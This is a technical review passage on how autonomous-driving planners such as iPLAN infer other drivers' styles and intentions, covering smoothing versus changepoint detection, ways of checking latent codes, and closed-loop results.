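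The real system also differs from plain smoothing because the encoder receives the old estimate as an input. The encoder could learn to stay close to that estimate, which would make the response even slower, or it could learn to overshoot. For example, if the right value jumped from 0 to 1 and the encoder output 10, the blend would reach 1 in a single step. Training might well encourage overshooting, since the loss measures forecasts that the decoder makes from the blended code.

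The figure of 23% is also too optimistic for iPLAN, because the errors aren't independent. The encoder works from the last ten states, so consecutive outputs share nine of them. If one bad position reading shifted the output by the same amount for all ten steps it stays in the window, then with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate would absorb 65% of that shift, compared with 10% of an error that lasted one step. The overlap also adds to the lag. For nine steps after a real change, the window still contains some of the old behaviour, so the encoder's output may itself take time to settle.

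### Drivers who change and drivers who have just appeared

The soft update has the same form as a GRU's update gate, except that a GRU recomputes its gate at each step, while $\eta$ is constant. The estimate therefore moves the same fraction of the way toward the newly inferred value after a sudden swerve as after a trivial wobble. The rule cannot give new evidence more weight when a large, persistent change suggests that the old estimate is out of date.

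iPLAN limits the damage with its instant incentive, which has no soft update, so if a patient driver suddenly decides to close a gap, that estimate can change straight away. It still depends partly on the style code, though, so an out-of-date code can hold it back. For several steps the policy may also get a new reading of the driver's behaviour alongside an old reading of the driver's temperament. In the workshop version of the paper, Wu and colleagues list roads with "sudden-changing behaviors" among the problems they have yet to address.

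Smoothing also delays the estimate for a car that has just come into view, since that estimate starts at zero, which is neutral. Suppose an aggressive driver at 37 m/s comes up behind a learning car doing 22 m/s. The learning car can detect vehicles up to 100 metres behind it, so it has less than seven seconds before the other car arrives. With one-second time steps and $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate would move 47% of the way from neutral to aggressive in six updates. With five steps a second, it would move 97% of the way in the time available. The paper leaves open which case is closer to the truth.

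The program could correct this pull towards zero by dividing the estimate by $1 - (1-\eta)^n$ after $n$ updates, which would cancel the effect of the starting value. But the first estimate would then be the raw encoder output, with all its noise, so the correction would make the estimate less steady at the start, when there is the least evidence. Wu and colleagues don't describe using it.

The neutral start has another drawback. If zero does stand for an ordinary driver, a car that appeared one step ago has nearly the same code as a car that has driven ordinarily for sixty steps. The policy should probably leave more room for the car that just appeared, but it can't tell the two apart from the code alone.

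### Soft updates against hard ones

Wu and colleagues compared the soft update with a hard update adapted from earlier robot-learning methods such as LILI. The hard update changes the style code only every 10 steps and holds it fixed in between. They also ran the comparison on a version of iPLAN with the style module but not the instant module.

The hard and soft versions performed about equally well in mild highway traffic, but the soft version earned clearly more reward in chaotic traffic. The paper isn't clear about which configuration showed this gain. The results caption attributes a large advantage to the full system, while the discussion links the improvement to the case without the instant module.

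Results on the simpler navigation task were mixed. In the easy scenario, which has three learning agents, the hard-update version without the instant module did best and full iPLAN came second. In the hard scenario, which adds a fourth agent that moves at random, the same hard-update version did worst and iPLAN did best. Wu and colleagues suggest that hard updating works poorly with a varied mix of agents. A simpler explanation may be that an agent moving at random has no style to discover, so any code the encoder produces for it is noise. A hard update holds one such code for ten steps, whereas a soft update averages many of them.

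These results are averages over five random seeds, so they are more reliable than the single-seed comparison of the L1 and L2 losses. However, Wu and colleagues again show only reward curves.

The soft version blends old and new estimates, but it also updates ten times as often, so either change could explain its advantage in the test. Wu and colleagues didn't report a version that replaces the code at every step without blending, which would separate the two effects. If $\eta$ were 0.1, the soft version would take longer to complete a change than the hard one, which would catch up fully within about ten steps once the encoder's output had settled. The soft version's advantage would then have to come from less noise or from starting to respond sooner.

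### Looking for the moment when behaviour switches

Instead of forgetting the past at a constant rate, the system can work out when the driver's behaviour changed and disregard what came before. Statisticians call detecting the change changepoint detection. Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) built it into a planner that they ran on a real car, in *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction*.

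Their system assumes that every driver is following one of a few hand-written policies. On a highway, these are staying in the lane, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right. At a junction, they are turning left, turning right, going straight and yielding. For each nearby vehicle, the system keeps the last 30 seconds of observed positions and velocities and looks for the most probable way to divide them into segments, each with its own policy.

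To score a candidate segment, the program simulates the policy forward from the start of the segment and measures how far the observed motion departs from the simulated path. For a segment of observations $z$ from time $s$ to time $t$, and a policy $\pi$ with $k_\pi$ adjustable parameters, the score is approximately

$$\log L(s,t,\pi) \approx \log p\left(z_{s+1:t}\mid \pi,\hat\theta\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,k_\pi \log(t-s)$$

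where $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameter values that fit the segment best. The last term is a penalty, which stops the program from explaining every wobble as a new decision. Suppose a policy has two parameters and the history contains 100 observations. Treating them as one segment costs a penalty of 4.6. Splitting them into two segments of 50 costs 3.9 for each, or 7.8 in all. The split therefore has to raise the log-likelihood by 3.2, which means making the observed motion 25 times as probable, just to break even. The method also includes a prior distribution over how long segments last, with a minimum length.

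An efficient search then finds the most probable set of switching times. Say a car kept to its lane for 25 seconds and has been moving left for the last five. A single lane-keeping segment fits the last five seconds badly, so the program should place a changepoint at the start of the move. It then refits every policy to the newest segment alone and turns the scores into probabilities. The 25 seconds of lane-keeping no longer count as evidence about what the driver is doing now, whereas with exponential smoothing they would lose weight gradually.

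Using only the newest segment works better for inferring a driver's intentions than for inferring their driving style. If a driver tailgates for 20 seconds and then changes lane, the newest segment contains only the lane change, so the method discards the evidence of tailgating. Galceran and colleagues allow for policies whose parameters represent driving style, but they fixed those parameters by hand in their experiments. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) estimates such parameters for individual drivers with a particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses at once.

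Galceran and colleagues tested their predictions on 67 vehicle tracks recorded by their car. On a divided highway, 18 tracks showed lane-following and 20 showed lane changes, and the other 29 came from a four-way junction with stop signs. Given the first half of a track, the system identified the vehicle's policy with more than 85% accuracy and precision. With less than 30% of a track it did poorly, because the early motion fitted several policies. Changepoint detection can remove the lag that old evidence causes, but the system still has to wait for new evidence.

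In a road test, an automated car followed one vehicle in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road while a second vehicle changed lanes twice, ending up on the far left. The automated car waited until the second vehicle began to leave the centre lane, then moved into that lane and overtook both.

The planner also keeps the car's behaviour steady by not allowing it to abandon a lane change halfway. At one point in the road test, keeping to the lane scored higher than continuing a lane change already under way, but the car completed the change. Galceran and colleagues attribute the higher score to a quirk in how their lane-change program plans from a position between lanes. The rule prevents needless switching of this kind, but it would also delay a justified change of plan.

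Frequent switches in the estimate can be a warning. Galceran and colleagues treat a vehicle as anomalous if no policy fits its motion well or if its best-fitting policy keeps changing. Their test flagged two bicycles and a bus making an unusually wide turn, and did not flag three ordinary cars. Six vehicles are too few to show how often the test would raise a false alarm.

The system can recognise that a driver has switched policy, but it doesn't predict the next switch. When it simulates the next ten seconds of traffic, each vehicle keeps the policy it started with, apart from built-in transitions such as returning to lane-keeping after a lane change.

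### Steady plans and steady forecasts

Several planners from 2026 smooth the ego vehicle's own plan instead of an estimate of another driver. *DA-WAM* (2026) generates 32 candidate paths at each step and gives each a final score, which is 0.875 times the path's own score plus 0.125 times its agreement with the path chosen at the previous step. If a path that continues the old plan scores 0.80 and has an agreement of 1, its final score is 0.825. Another path that scores 0.90 but has an agreement of only 0.2 gets 0.8125, so the car keeps to its plan. If that path's agreement were 0.5, its final score would be 0.85 and the car would switch to it.

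The weights resemble those of a soft update, but *DA-WAM* chooses one of the paths instead of averaging them. This matters when the options differ in kind, because averaging a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a path into the obstacle. Averaging codes can fail similarly, because a point halfway between the codes for "about to yield" and "about to go" may not describe anything a driver would do.

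*Expand-and-Prune* (2026) carries some of the previous step's candidate paths forward, keeping more of them if the planner's uncertainty was high and fewer if it was low. iPLAN's constant $\eta$ does not adjust the amount of memory in this way.

Improving individual plans doesn't guarantee that successive plans will be more consistent. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trained a planner on many scored alternatives to the path that a human driver took. On 5,462 simulated continuations of difficult scenes, the larger training set improved the planner's scores for avoiding collisions, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3. The training judged each path separately, so it didn't discourage changes from one plan to the next. iPLAN's forecasting loss doesn't discourage changes between successive estimates either, but the soft update limits them.

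*ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports the inconsistency between its plans on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. The inconsistency was 1.04 metres for plans reaching 4 seconds ahead and 1.60 metres for plans reaching 6 seconds ahead. The baseline, an earlier planner, was 0.15 metres worse at 4 seconds but only 0.01 metres worse at 6.

*Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) proposes a test of whether forecasts of other road users stay steady. When two road users' paths interact, the test classifies each forecast by whether the two will pass each other clockwise or counterclockwise, which at a crossing depends on who goes first. The forecasts pass if the most likely answer changes no more than once as the scene unfolds, since a model should be able to correct itself. The paper cites earlier work in which this kind of consistency affected how well a planner drove in simulation. The test measures only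 steadiness, so a model that predicted the wrong order of crossing at every step would pass.

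## How can an estimate be checked when the intention is never observed?

A steady estimate can still be wrong. If iPLAN's style code for a patient driver settles on values that usually go with aggressive drivers, smoothing will keep it there. Recordings of real traffic contain positions and speeds but not drivers' true styles, so researchers can't check the code directly. Instead, they test it against what the car does next. If the code is right, the decoder that uses it should predict the vehicle's next states well.

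### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasting work uses two scores. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all the predicted steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. For a forecast of $T$ steps, with actual positions $p_t$ and predicted positions $\hat p_t$,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\right\rVert_2, \qquad \text{FDE} = \left\lVert \hat p_T - p_T\right\rVert_2$$

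If a five-step forecast misses by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.2 metres, the ADE is 1.0 metre and the FDE is 2.2.

These scores mean little without a comparison. The simplest is the constant-velocity baseline, which assumes that a car will keep its present speed and direction. It does well on an open motorway, where most cars do this most of the time, but badly where drivers differ. In the earlier car-following example, the timid driver braked at 1.2 m/s² in the same position where the aggressive one accelerated at 0.9 m/s². If they kept that up for three seconds, the constant-velocity forecast would put the timid driver 5.4 metres too far ahead and the aggressive driver about 4 metres too far back. A good style code should remove these errors, so the comparison should use stretches of driving where style makes a difference.

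Public recordings contain too few such stretches. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the large datasets as heavily skewed toward uneventful straight driving. They also cite earlier evidence that a driving model can do well on standard benchmarks using only the ego vehicle's state.

### When the best forecast is a path nobody takes

Suppose half the drivers at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, and nothing in their motion so far tells them apart. Three seconds later, each car is 10 metres to the left or right of where it would have been if it had gone straight. A forecast of "straight ahead" is wrong by 10 metres every time. A forecast of "left" is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 metres the other half, so its average error is also 10 metres. But the average squared error is 100 for "straight ahead" and 200 for "left".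 A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to predict "straight ahead", a path into the wall opposite the junction that no driver takes.

iPLAN's loss uses absolute errors, so in this example left, right and every point in between tie at 10 metres. If 60% of drivers turned left, "left" would be the best forecast, with an average error of 8 metres. Somebody does take that path, but the forecast is wrong for four drivers in ten.

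If a system has to submit a single path, its error in the example is 10 metres even when it has correctly worked out that the driver is equally likely to go either way. A system that assumes every car goes straight has the same error. Evaluators often address this by letting a model submit several forecasts and scoring only the closest, which gives the measures minADE and minFDE. *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* (2025) reports both for each driving style on the nuScenes recordings. Submitting both turns would reduce the minFDE in the example to zero, but a model that always lists both turns would also score zero, even when the driver has plainly started turning left. The same paper reports brierFDE, which in its standard form adds $(1-p)^2$ to the error, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to its closest forecast. This adds 0.25 if the model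 gives each turn 50%, and 0.01 if it gives the correct turn 90%.

### A decoder that can do without the code

iPLAN's style decoder also receives the raw history, so a low forecasting error could come entirely from that history. If a car has lost 1 m/s in each of the last three steps, the decoder can predict further slowing regardless of what the code contains.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an encoder-decoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of one code, and whose loss penalizes codes that carry a lot of information. Sometimes the decoder learns to ignore the code, which researchers call posterior collapse. *VAE^2* (2021) describes this in video prediction when the decoder gets the observed frames along with the code, since a large enough network can fit the future from the frames alone. *Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* (2020) reports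 that a decoder with an informative enough input could ignore the code with no loss in reconstruction quality. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that correlation between the input and the output is one cause of collapse in linear models, and a car's past and future motion are very strongly correlated.

*Conditional Flow Variational Autoencoders for Structured Sequence Prediction* (2019) tested a conditional variational autoencoder on highD, a set of drone recordings of real traffic on German highways, and drew five forecasts for each of 128 cars. The forecasts for each car were nearly identical, and all of them showed the car staying in its lane, including those for a car that changed lanes.

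The comparison with iPLAN is imperfect, because iPLAN's loss has no penalty on information and so nothing drives the decoder away from the code.

Anyone with a trained copy of iPLAN could test whether its decoder uses the codes by setting them all to zero, or by shuffling them so that each car gets another car's code. If shuffling raises the ADE from, say, 1.0 metre to 1.6, the decoder depends on the codes. If the ADE stays at 1.0, the decoder isn't using them. Shuffling is probably the fairer test because the codes keep realistic values, while the decoder might rarely receive all zeros outside the first few steps. Swapping codes only between cars whose last ten states look alike would be fairer still, because any rise in the error would then come from what the codes hold about earlier behaviour. Even that wouldn't prove that the code adds anything a decoder couldn't get from the history.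 To test that, somebody would have to train a decoder without the code and compare the two.

Wu and colleagues report none of these tests. Their paper gives no forecasting error, such as ADE or FDE, and no comparison with constant velocity. They score every variant by reward or by driving measures such as speed and survival time. They warn that cars in real traffic might predict other vehicles' states inaccurately, with hazardous results, but they don't report how accurate the predictions are in their own simulator. If a car drives better with the codes, the codes must contain something useful, but that could be a summary of recent speeds rather than a driving style.

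### Rebuilding a drive from two numbers

*Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) closes this loophole by withholding the history from the decoder. This is a different group from the one behind the merging simulations described earlier. In left-hand traffic, their simulated car has to turn right at a T-junction with no lights or stop signs, so it must cross one lane and merge into the next. Conservative drivers let it in, but aggressive drivers ignore it and will hit it if it pulls out in front of them.

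The encoder, a GRU, reads a trajectory in which each step has only two values: how far the car has moved since the start, and its distance from the car ahead. It outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for a code of two numbers, and the program draws the code $z$ from that distribution. The decoder, another GRU, then has to rebuild the whole trajectory. At each step it receives only $z$ and its own previous output. It never gets the real positions, so any difference between two rebuilt trajectories must have come through the code. The loss adds a penalty on information to the rebuilding error:

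$$\text{loss} = \text{rebuilding error} + \beta\sum_{k=1}^{2}\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\ln\sigma_k^2\right)$$

The rebuilding error is the L2 distance between the recorded trajectory and the rebuilt one, and $k$ runs over the two numbers in the code. The sum that $\beta$ multiplies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard bell curve. It is zero when both means are 0 and both spreads are 1, which makes the code pure noise.

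Liu, Chang and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ on the divergence penalty to $5\times10^{-8}$. A very informative code, with $\mu=3$ and $\sigma=0.1$ for both numbers, has a divergence of about 12.6, so the penalty adds about 0.0000006 to the loss. If the network measures distance in metres, that is equivalent to a reconstruction error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. A penalty this small barely discourages the network from using the code, so it can hardly cause a collapse.

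The researchers trained the network on two thirds of about 696,000 simulated trajectories and kept the rest for testing. Training used no labels, but the simulator had assigned every driver a type, so they could check the network's codes against those types afterwards. They froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its codes, which amounts to finding the straight line that best separates the two types in a two-dimensional plot. The classifier identified the driver type correctly for 98.08% of the test trajectories. With codes from their version of an earlier design, described in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior* (Morton and Kochenderfer, 2017), the figure was 60.22%. Guessing would score 50% if the two types were equally common.

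Most of the trajectories that stayed ambiguous were either very short, which gave the encoder little data, or had intermediate gaps. One car, for example, kept an average distance between those of a typical aggressive driver and a typical conservative one. The codes also reflected factors unrelated to temperament. Cars whose leader had driven out of the scene ended up at the edges of the two clusters.

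The 98% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the simulator makes the driver types easy to tell apart. Aggressive drivers keep gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 metres and want to travel at 3 m/s, while conservative drivers keep gaps of 0.5 to 0.7 metres and want to travel at 2.4 m/s. A classifier that used only a car's average speed and average gap might do nearly as well, but Liu, Chang and colleagues didn't report one. Another useful control would be to run the same kind of classifier on codes from an untrained encoder. Random weights scramble the input but still preserve information about it, so only the accuracy above that control's result comes from training the encoder.

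A more serious problem with the 98% is that it depends on how the simulator was built. Liu, Chang and colleagues recorded the trajectories before the automated car entered the scene, so none of them shows a driver yielding to it or refusing to. The code captures how closely and how fast a driver follows, and this predicts yielding only because the simulator links the two. On a real road, someone who follows closely might still be willing to let another car in.

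### Why the earlier design scored 60%

Morton and Kochenderfer also used a recurrent encoder that produces a two-number code, but their second network predicts the driver's acceleration and turn rate at each moment instead of rebuilding the trajectory. This network has no memory and uses only the code and the current state, which might force the encoder to supply the driver's style.

Liu, Chang and colleagues argue that it has the opposite effect. If the task is to predict what a driver is doing right now, the most useful information the encoder can pass on is short-term, such as how hard the car is braking. Their version of the design gave the encoder the car's acceleration at every step, which is what the second network had to predict. The resulting codes grouped cars by whether they were slowing down or holding their speed, and mixed up the two types of driver.

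That explanation is plausible, but it can't be complete, because the design worked in Morton and Kochenderfer's own test. They simulated four classes of driver on an oval track: passive, aggressive, tailgating and speeding. The encoder got no labels and wasn't told how many classes there were, yet its codes for the four were largely distinct. Their conditions were easier, though. Drivers' desired speeds ranged from 10 to 30 m/s, and each scene contained only one class, so no aggressive driver got stuck behind a passive one and had to drive like it. Liu, Chang and colleagues also cut the weight on the information penalty to a millionth of the original value, although the two losses aren't on the same scale. The design seems able to detect a style that shows in almost every second of driving but to miss one that shows only faintly.

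Besides sorting codes into groups, Morton and Kochenderfer set the code by hand and found that it clearly controlled how the simulated car drove. Cars that started at about 20 m/s were travelling at roughly 10, 15 or 30 m/s five seconds later, depending on the code. With another car in front, the code for an aggressive driver produced much closer following than the code for a speeder.

Their forecasting comparison is weaker evidence. The network with codes predicted speeds better than a recurrent network without them. But by their description, the encoder was given the whole five-second drive that the network then had to reproduce, while the recurrent network was given only the five seconds before it. Because the codes were computed from the drive being predicted, they should produce a good forecast.

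### Two good parts that failed together

If labels exist, a system can learn from them directly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, trained a classifier to label each driver at a simulated T-junction as conservative or aggressive, and a policy that uses the labels to decide when to go. They trained the two at the same time, as separate networks. The policy received the true labels during training and the classifier's guesses during testing. Ma and colleagues reasoned that true labels would help the policy find a reward it would rarely reach by chance, and that separate networks would keep the two tasks from interfering with each other. Versions in which the tasks shared an encoder did worse at both.

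Their drivers were harder to tell apart than those in the later study. All of them wanted to travel at 3 m/s. When they noticed the automated car, conservative drivers shrank the gap to the car ahead to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size, and aggressive drivers shrank it to between 0.4 and 0.7. Two thirds of each type therefore fall between 0.5 and 0.7, where the ranges overlap. If the gap were the only clue and each driver chose it once, even the best possible classifier would be right only 67% of the time. The best version of the system completed the turn in about 30% of attempts, compared with about 20% for versions that used the same kind of network for both jobs. The traffic was so dense that the car often ran out of time waiting for a safe gap, and crashes made up less than half of the failures.

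Liu, Chang and colleagues built this pairing for their own comparison. The classifier was 96% accurate by itself and the policy drove well with true labels, but the success rate fell sharply when the two were combined. The policy had trained only on correct labels, so it hadn't learned to allow for mistakes. Even at 96% accuracy, at least one label would be wrong about a third of the time in a scene with ten cars, assuming independent errors. If a driver is wrongly labeled "conservative", the automated car may pull out in front of somebody who won't brake.

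Their own policy trained on the learned codes, including the errors, so it could learn how far to trust them. They tried three mixes of conservative and aggressive drivers and tested each method on 500 new episodes. Their policy's success rate averaged 2 percentage points below that of a policy given the true labels, and it came closer to that policy than the other methods did in every mix. They attributed the remaining gap to ambiguous drivers and noise in the codes.

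A gap of 2 points is evidence that the code contains most of the information the labels would have provided for this task. The evidence is indirect because the policy has its own memory and can infer some of a driver's character without the code. A policy with no information about driver types partly managed this, but performed worse. The comparison may also understate how well the original system performs. Ma and colleagues trained the classifier on the policy's own driving, partly so that it would face the same situations in training and testing, while Liu, Chang and colleagues trained it beforehand.

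### What recent tests find inside the codes

Real recordings rarely include labels for style, but some identify the driver, which allows another check. Two drives by the same person should produce similar codes even if the situations differ. Zink, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Scenario Controller Parameter Transformation from Real-World Driving Data through Flow Matching*, built this requirement into a system that turns a driver's approach to a slower car into a profile of that driver. Training brings the profile from a single approach closer to the profile from several approaches by the same person. The profile must also distinguish between drivers, not manoeuvres; iPLAN's training doesn't include this requirement for its eight numbers. The data came from a Volkswagen fleet with more than 170 drivers, but Zink and colleagues used only the six with the most recorded approaches,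 271 approaches in all.

*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much of the variation in driving depends on the driver. Its 16 "drivers" are a human reference and a collection of mostly automated planners. Knowing the driver accounted for 46% of the variation in lateral jerk, which is how abruptly a car's sideways acceleration changes. It accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in average speed, because the road and the traffic determine that. In the simulators, however, speed is one of the clearest differences between driver types, both in iPLAN's traffic and at the T-junction in the 2021 study. An encoder that learned to recognise temperament by speed might therefore mostly be recognising traffic conditions on a real road, although human drivers may differ from one another in speed more than planners do.

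When codes have no labels or names, it is easy to test them by accident against categories derived from the trajectories themselves. *LAP* (2025) reports that the codes in its planner form separate groups according to the "intent" of a trajectory, but an algorithm had assigned those intent labels by sorting trajectories into ten groups by shape. The result therefore shows that similar trajectories get similar codes, but it is not evidence of what any driver intended.

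Reading a code one number at a time can also mislead. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests how well each number in the code of a traffic-scene generator predicts physical properties of a manoeuvre. One number accounts for about 75% of the variation in speed at both the start and the end of the manoeuvre. For the accelerations before and after it, the best single number accounts for only about 11%, far less than the whole code does. An engineer looking for a single number that meant "brakes hard" would probably not find one, even though the code contained that information.

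In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) study opponents in games such as poker and simulated football, and question whether forecasting any one thing captures intention. The opponent's next move matters in rock-paper-scissors, while in chess it is more important to anticipate the position many moves ahead. They trained separate encoders to predict an opponent's actions, its observations, future states of the game and the player's own future rewards, and the system learned how to weight them. This mixture matched or beat the best existing methods across their games. By the same reasoning, an encoder for merging might do better to predict whether the driver behind the gap yields than where that driver will be in ten time steps.

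Finally, *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) points out that a classifier may find information in a model's internal code that the planner never uses. Jeon and colleagues tested for this by changing the information and observing the effect on the plan. They first trained linear probes to read, from inside three driving models, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later, and compared the results with probes on the raw input to isolate what the models had added. Before a collision, the probes picked up the other vehicle strongly only in the last ten steps, about one second, which was too late to avoid the crash.

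They then altered a model's internal numbers to change its prediction for one vehicle, and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan changed too. It did in 36 of 59 scenes for a model that imitates human drivers, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for one that forecasts several vehicles at once. These models predict where vehicles will be, not how their drivers behave. The same experiment would be easier with iPLAN, because its codes are separate inputs to the policy. An engineer could replace a patient driver's code with a tailgater's and see whether the car behind or in front of that driver leaves more room.

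## Does inferring other drivers' style or future make the car drive better?

When Jeon and colleagues altered a driving model's forecast for one vehicle, the ego vehicle's plan changed in just over 60% of scenes, but a changed plan can be better or worse. To learn whether estimates of other drivers improve the driving, researchers have to let the car act on them and score the resulting driving, which they call closed-loop testing. Open-loop testing only compares a forecast or plan with a recording. Wu and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of iPLAN with and without each of its two inference modules, so their results directly address whether estimating a driver's style is useful.

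### iPLAN with and without each module

Their main measure is the success rate, the share of learning cars that finish the 90-step episode without a collision. They tested each version over 64 episodes with five learning cars apiece, so each rate covers 320 cars. The version with neither module is a plain reinforcement-learning policy that receives its neighbours' positions and speeds but no estimates about their drivers. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

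| Version | Mild: success (%) | Mild: steps survived | Mild: speed (m/s) | Chaotic: success (%) | Chaotic: steps survived | Chaotic: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither module | 49.1 ± 7.4 | 66.1 ± 4.1 | 22.6 | 42.5 ± 7.1 | 67.0 ± 3.6 | 22.3 |
| Style module only | 45.6 ± 6.3 | 64.1 ± 4.3 | 22.6 | 35.3 ± 5.7 | 63.2 ± 3.5 | 21.7 |
| Instant module only | 68.4 ± 6.6 | 75.5 ± 3.6 | 22.1 | 61.9 ± 6.4 | 71.2 ± 3.8 | 20.9 |
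| Both modules | 68.4 ± 5.9 | 70.6 ± 3.8 | 22.9 | 67.8 ± 5.9 | 76.2 ± 3.3 | 21.6 |

Adding the instant module to the plain policy raised the success rate by 19.4 points in both mild and chaotic traffic. Adding the style module on top changed nothing in mild traffic, but added another 5.9 points in chaotic traffic, or 19 cars out of 320. The instant module's gain is well outside what chance would produce, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 29 points. The interval for the style module's 5.9 points runs from about −3 to +15, so the module might prevent many crashes in chaotic traffic or none. If its true gain is 5.9 points, a test would need about 280 episodes per version, not 64, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

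The style module did not help by itself. Cars with only that module finished less often than cars with neither module in both kinds of traffic, although the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The module gives the policy eight extra numbers for each of up to 15 neighbours, and the policy has to learn how to use them.

Adding the style module to the instant module lengthened survival time by 5 steps in chaotic traffic but shortened it by 5 steps in mild traffic. Wu and colleagues suggest that style matters more when there are many aggressive drivers, whose behaviour is hard to predict from the current scene. That explanation is reasonable, but both differences fall just short of statistical significance and may be noise.

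The style module's clearest effect is on speed. Cars with both modules drove 0.9 m/s faster in mild traffic and 0.7 m/s faster in chaotic traffic than cars with only the instant module, and they crashed no more often. These gaps are several times larger than the intervals around the speeds. A gain of two or three kilometres per hour is modest, but it suggests that the codes contain information the policy can use.

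Wu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their results. They call the fall from 67.8% to 61.9% significant and say it "clearly indicates" that automated vehicles need the style module to survive in chaotic traffic. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they say it remains ambiguous whether simpler or mixed conditions call for both modules. Given these numbers, the same caution should apply to chaotic traffic.

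The style module may also provide little extra information in this simulator, because the policy without it can already recognise most aggressive drivers from their current speed. Inferring style did help at Liu, Chang and colleagues' simulated T-junction, where a driver's style determined whether they yielded.

Even the instant module's gain may not come from inferring what drivers intend. Its graph attention and recurrent networks might improve the policy's driving even if their output doesn't reflect anyone's intentions. Testing the same networks without the forecasting loss would help separate the two explanations, but Wu and colleagues report no such test.

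### Other learning methods and denser traffic

Wu and colleagues also compared iPLAN with two methods that train the cars together, using information from all of them, and then let each car drive alone. One of these, QMIX, has no inference module. It finished 67.5% of the time in mild traffic, about the same as iPLAN, but only 19.7% of the time in chaotic traffic. The "48.1% higher success rate" in the abstract is the difference, in percentage points, between iPLAN and QMIX in chaotic traffic.

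A later test of QMIX in the same chaotic traffic gave 38.1%, a change of 18 points. The two tests used different training runs and different numbers of episodes. The change is three times the style module's apparent gain, so the intervals in the table may understate how much results vary between training runs.

In that later test, Wu and colleagues added iPLAN's modules to both of the jointly trained methods. QMIX's success rate rose from 38.1% to 54.4%, but its reward fell from 54.3 to 50.5. They conclude, mainly from the reward, that the modules didn't help, though somebody who cared about collisions would conclude the opposite from QMIX's success rate. The other method, MAPPO, didn't improve by either measure. With or without the modules, its cars drove at 29.9 m/s, the top of the speed range that earns a reward, so estimates of neighbouring cars were probably of little use.

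Wu and colleagues then doubled the density of the chaotic traffic. iPLAN's success rate was 50.6% (± 9.3) and MAPPO's was 18.1% (± 4.4). iPLAN's cars survived for 56 steps on average, against 36 for MAPPO's, and averaged 19.8 m/s, just below the speed at which the reward for going faster begins. The test used one random seed and 32 episodes, and the only competitor, MAPPO, had finished just 16.3% of the time at ordinary density. No version was tested with either module removed, so the results can't show what inference contributed. They do suggest that iPLAN gets considerably worse in denser traffic, where estimates of other drivers should be most useful.

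### Planners that receive the true future

A style estimate helps a planner mainly by improving its forecast of what another driver will do. A perfect forecast should therefore help at least as much, and in simulation researchers can supply one. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, did this with three planners that combine forecasting and planning:

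- DTPP builds a tree of possible manoeuvres for the ego vehicle, forecasts how the traffic would respond to each, and ranks them with a learned cost function.
- GameFormer predicts everybody's path at once, including the ego vehicle's, and revises the predictions over several rounds so that each path takes account of the others.
- DIPP starts with a predicted path for the ego vehicle and adjusts it by numerical optimisation, so that it stays clear of where the other vehicles should be.

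They also tested GameFormer's forecasts with DIPP's optimiser. Each planner ran with its own learned forecasts, with the true future, and with no forecasts. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine progress, collisions, near misses, speeding and comfort. The ordinary benchmark has 1,118 scenarios from recorded drives, most of them uneventful. The interactive benchmark, interPlan, has 80 difficult scenarios, such as getting round parked vehicles or changing lanes in heavy traffic. In the results below, the surrounding cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they can react to the ego vehicle.

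| Planner | Ordinary: learned | Ordinary: perfect | Ordinary: none | Interactive: learned | Interactive: perfect | Interactive: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer | 35.0 | 34.8 | 26.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

On the ordinary benchmark, removing the forecasts lowered these planners' scores by 8 to 30 points, so the planners did use them. Replacing the learned forecasts with perfect ones changed the scores by between −4.2 and +1.4 points. On the interactive benchmark, where knowing the future should matter most, every planner scored lower with perfect forecasts than with its own. Some of these drops are small. GameFormer's drop from 4.1 to 3.3 is less than the 1.25 points that one of the 80 scenarios can be worth. The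 drops of 12 points for DTPP and 8 for DIPP are harder to dismiss.

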